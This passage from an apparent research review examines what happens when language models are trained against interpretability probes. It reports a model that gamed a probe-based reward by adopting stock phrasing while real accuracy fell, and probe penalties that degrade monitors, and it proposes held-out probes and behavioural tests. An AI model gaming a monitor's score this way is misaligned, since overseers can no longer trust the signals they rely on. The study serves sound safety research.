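Wehner and Fritz also added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty during ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on toxic comments without the penalty raised the toxicity rate to 38%, and the penalty only reduced that to 35%. The training probes' AUC ended between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Retrained probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973, so the information was still readable.

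### Small experiments on rewards and fresh probes

A Stanford course project gives a clearer example of a probe's score ceasing to track correctness when it becomes the reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to combine a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether the answer would be right. They then trained the model further with the probe's score as the only reward. The average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while an exact checker's score fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

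The probe had partly learned a style associated with correct answers. In a second run, which started from an earlier checkpoint, every reply ended up containing at least three of seven stock features, such as "step by step", compared with 15% of replies from the model trained with the exact checker. The correlation between these features and correctness was 0.32 in the model trained with the checker and 0.03 after training on the probe.

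Yeung and Ramaswamy also steered along the probe's direction before and after the first run, and compared the results with a random push of equal size. As a control, they steered along another direction that predicted correctness but had not been part of the reward. The figures are differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Push relative to activation length | Probe direction, before | Probe direction, after | Other direction, after |
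|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.2 | +4.1 | −1.6 |
| 1 | +2.1 | +8.3 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −3.1 | −5.2 | 0.0 |

They conclude that training had made an inert direction partly causal, but the evidence is weak. With about 97 test cases per condition, the standard error of each difference is roughly 6 points, so even the 8.3-point difference could easily be chance. Most of that difference comes from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%. The push along the probe's direction raised accuracy only to 25.3%. The idea still deserves a larger test because, if it is right, a causal result from before probe training can't be assumed to hold afterwards.

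Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score prevented the collapse. A wrong answer could then receive at most 0.1, however high its probe score was. This safeguard requires an exact checker, which is rarely available for properties such as honesty.

An informal experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model compared the original probes with freshly fitted ones at 11 checkpoints of preference training. The two original probes, one for fabrication and one for weak reasoning, had supplied the preferences. Their AUCs stayed near 0.50 and 0.34 respectively, while the AUC of a freshly fitted probe rose from 0.472 to 0.528. The experimenters concluded that the model had learned something in a direction the original probes did not measure.

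These numbers don't support that conclusion. The fabrication probe was already at chance before training, so it had no accuracy to lose. The reasoning probe's 0.34 becomes 0.66 with the sign reversed, which is better than any of the fresh probes. And 0.528 is close to chance, since an uninformative probe's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 examples in each class. The steady rise suggests something changed gradually during training, but the experiment can't show what.

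### Training a model to stay readable

Dingeto used training pressure for the opposite purpose, to make chosen information easier to read. The extra linear classifiers described earlier, called heads, learn together with the model:

total loss = next-token loss + weight × head loss

The heads in Pythia-160M had to detect which of a list of words had appeared in the recent text. The correct answers come from the text itself, so the model can't change them, and the heads adapt as its activations drift. But the model and the heads can still adapt to each other in ways that don't help other readers. Dingeto therefore measured readability only with independently fitted probes:

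| Words | Head loss | Weight | Extra next-token loss (nats) | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An extra loss of 0.010 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, and the interval for that figure includes zero. For 512 words, the reduction is between 13% and 18%. Words outside the list didn't become easier to read, so a developer has to decide in advance what to keep readable.

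One head, trained on 512 words with an unbalanced loss, shows why the independent probes were necessary. It met its training objective, but fresh probes recovered none of the information that training was meant to add. Most of the words were rare, so the head could get a low loss by always predicting "absent". If a word appears in 1% of passages, giving it a constant probability of 1% produces a loss of only 0.056 nats, compared with 0.693 for a fifty-fifty guess. Balancing the loss removes this shortcut by giving more weight to mistakes on the rare "present" cases.

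Most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps of training without the heads. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.849 and 0.900 for the two groups of words, compared with 0.789 and 0.812 without it.

### What to keep out of training

Some critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because it may ruin the tools developers need for auditing. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Nanda (2026) is unsure whether this kind of training would be beneficial on balance for frontier models, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. The experiments above support continuing the research, as long as developers don't use the score of the probe they trained against as evidence that the training worked.

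**Developers should keep at least one probe out of training.** They should fit it to different labelled examples and shouldn't use it to choose checkpoints or training settings, since repeated selection can also favour models on which it happens to fail. After training, they should test this probe unchanged, then refit it on fixed, labelled texts and test it again. Even if both tests succeed, the model may be as harmful as before.

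Settling that requires a behavioural test, and someone should read the replies as well as score them, because an automatic harmfulness score can't distinguish a sensible refusal from broken text or an irrelevant reply such as a fajita recipe. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmless data would also show how easily the old behaviour returns.

For the causal test, the developer should erase the refitted probe's subspace, run the usual random controls, and train a new probe afterwards. If harmful compliance returns, the model was probably using its encoding of harmfulness to avoid complying. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a related test in which deleting refusal directions raised the original Llama assistant's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. The small change is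 expected because these models hardly ever refuse, and it doesn't show whether they rely on their encoding of harmfulness.
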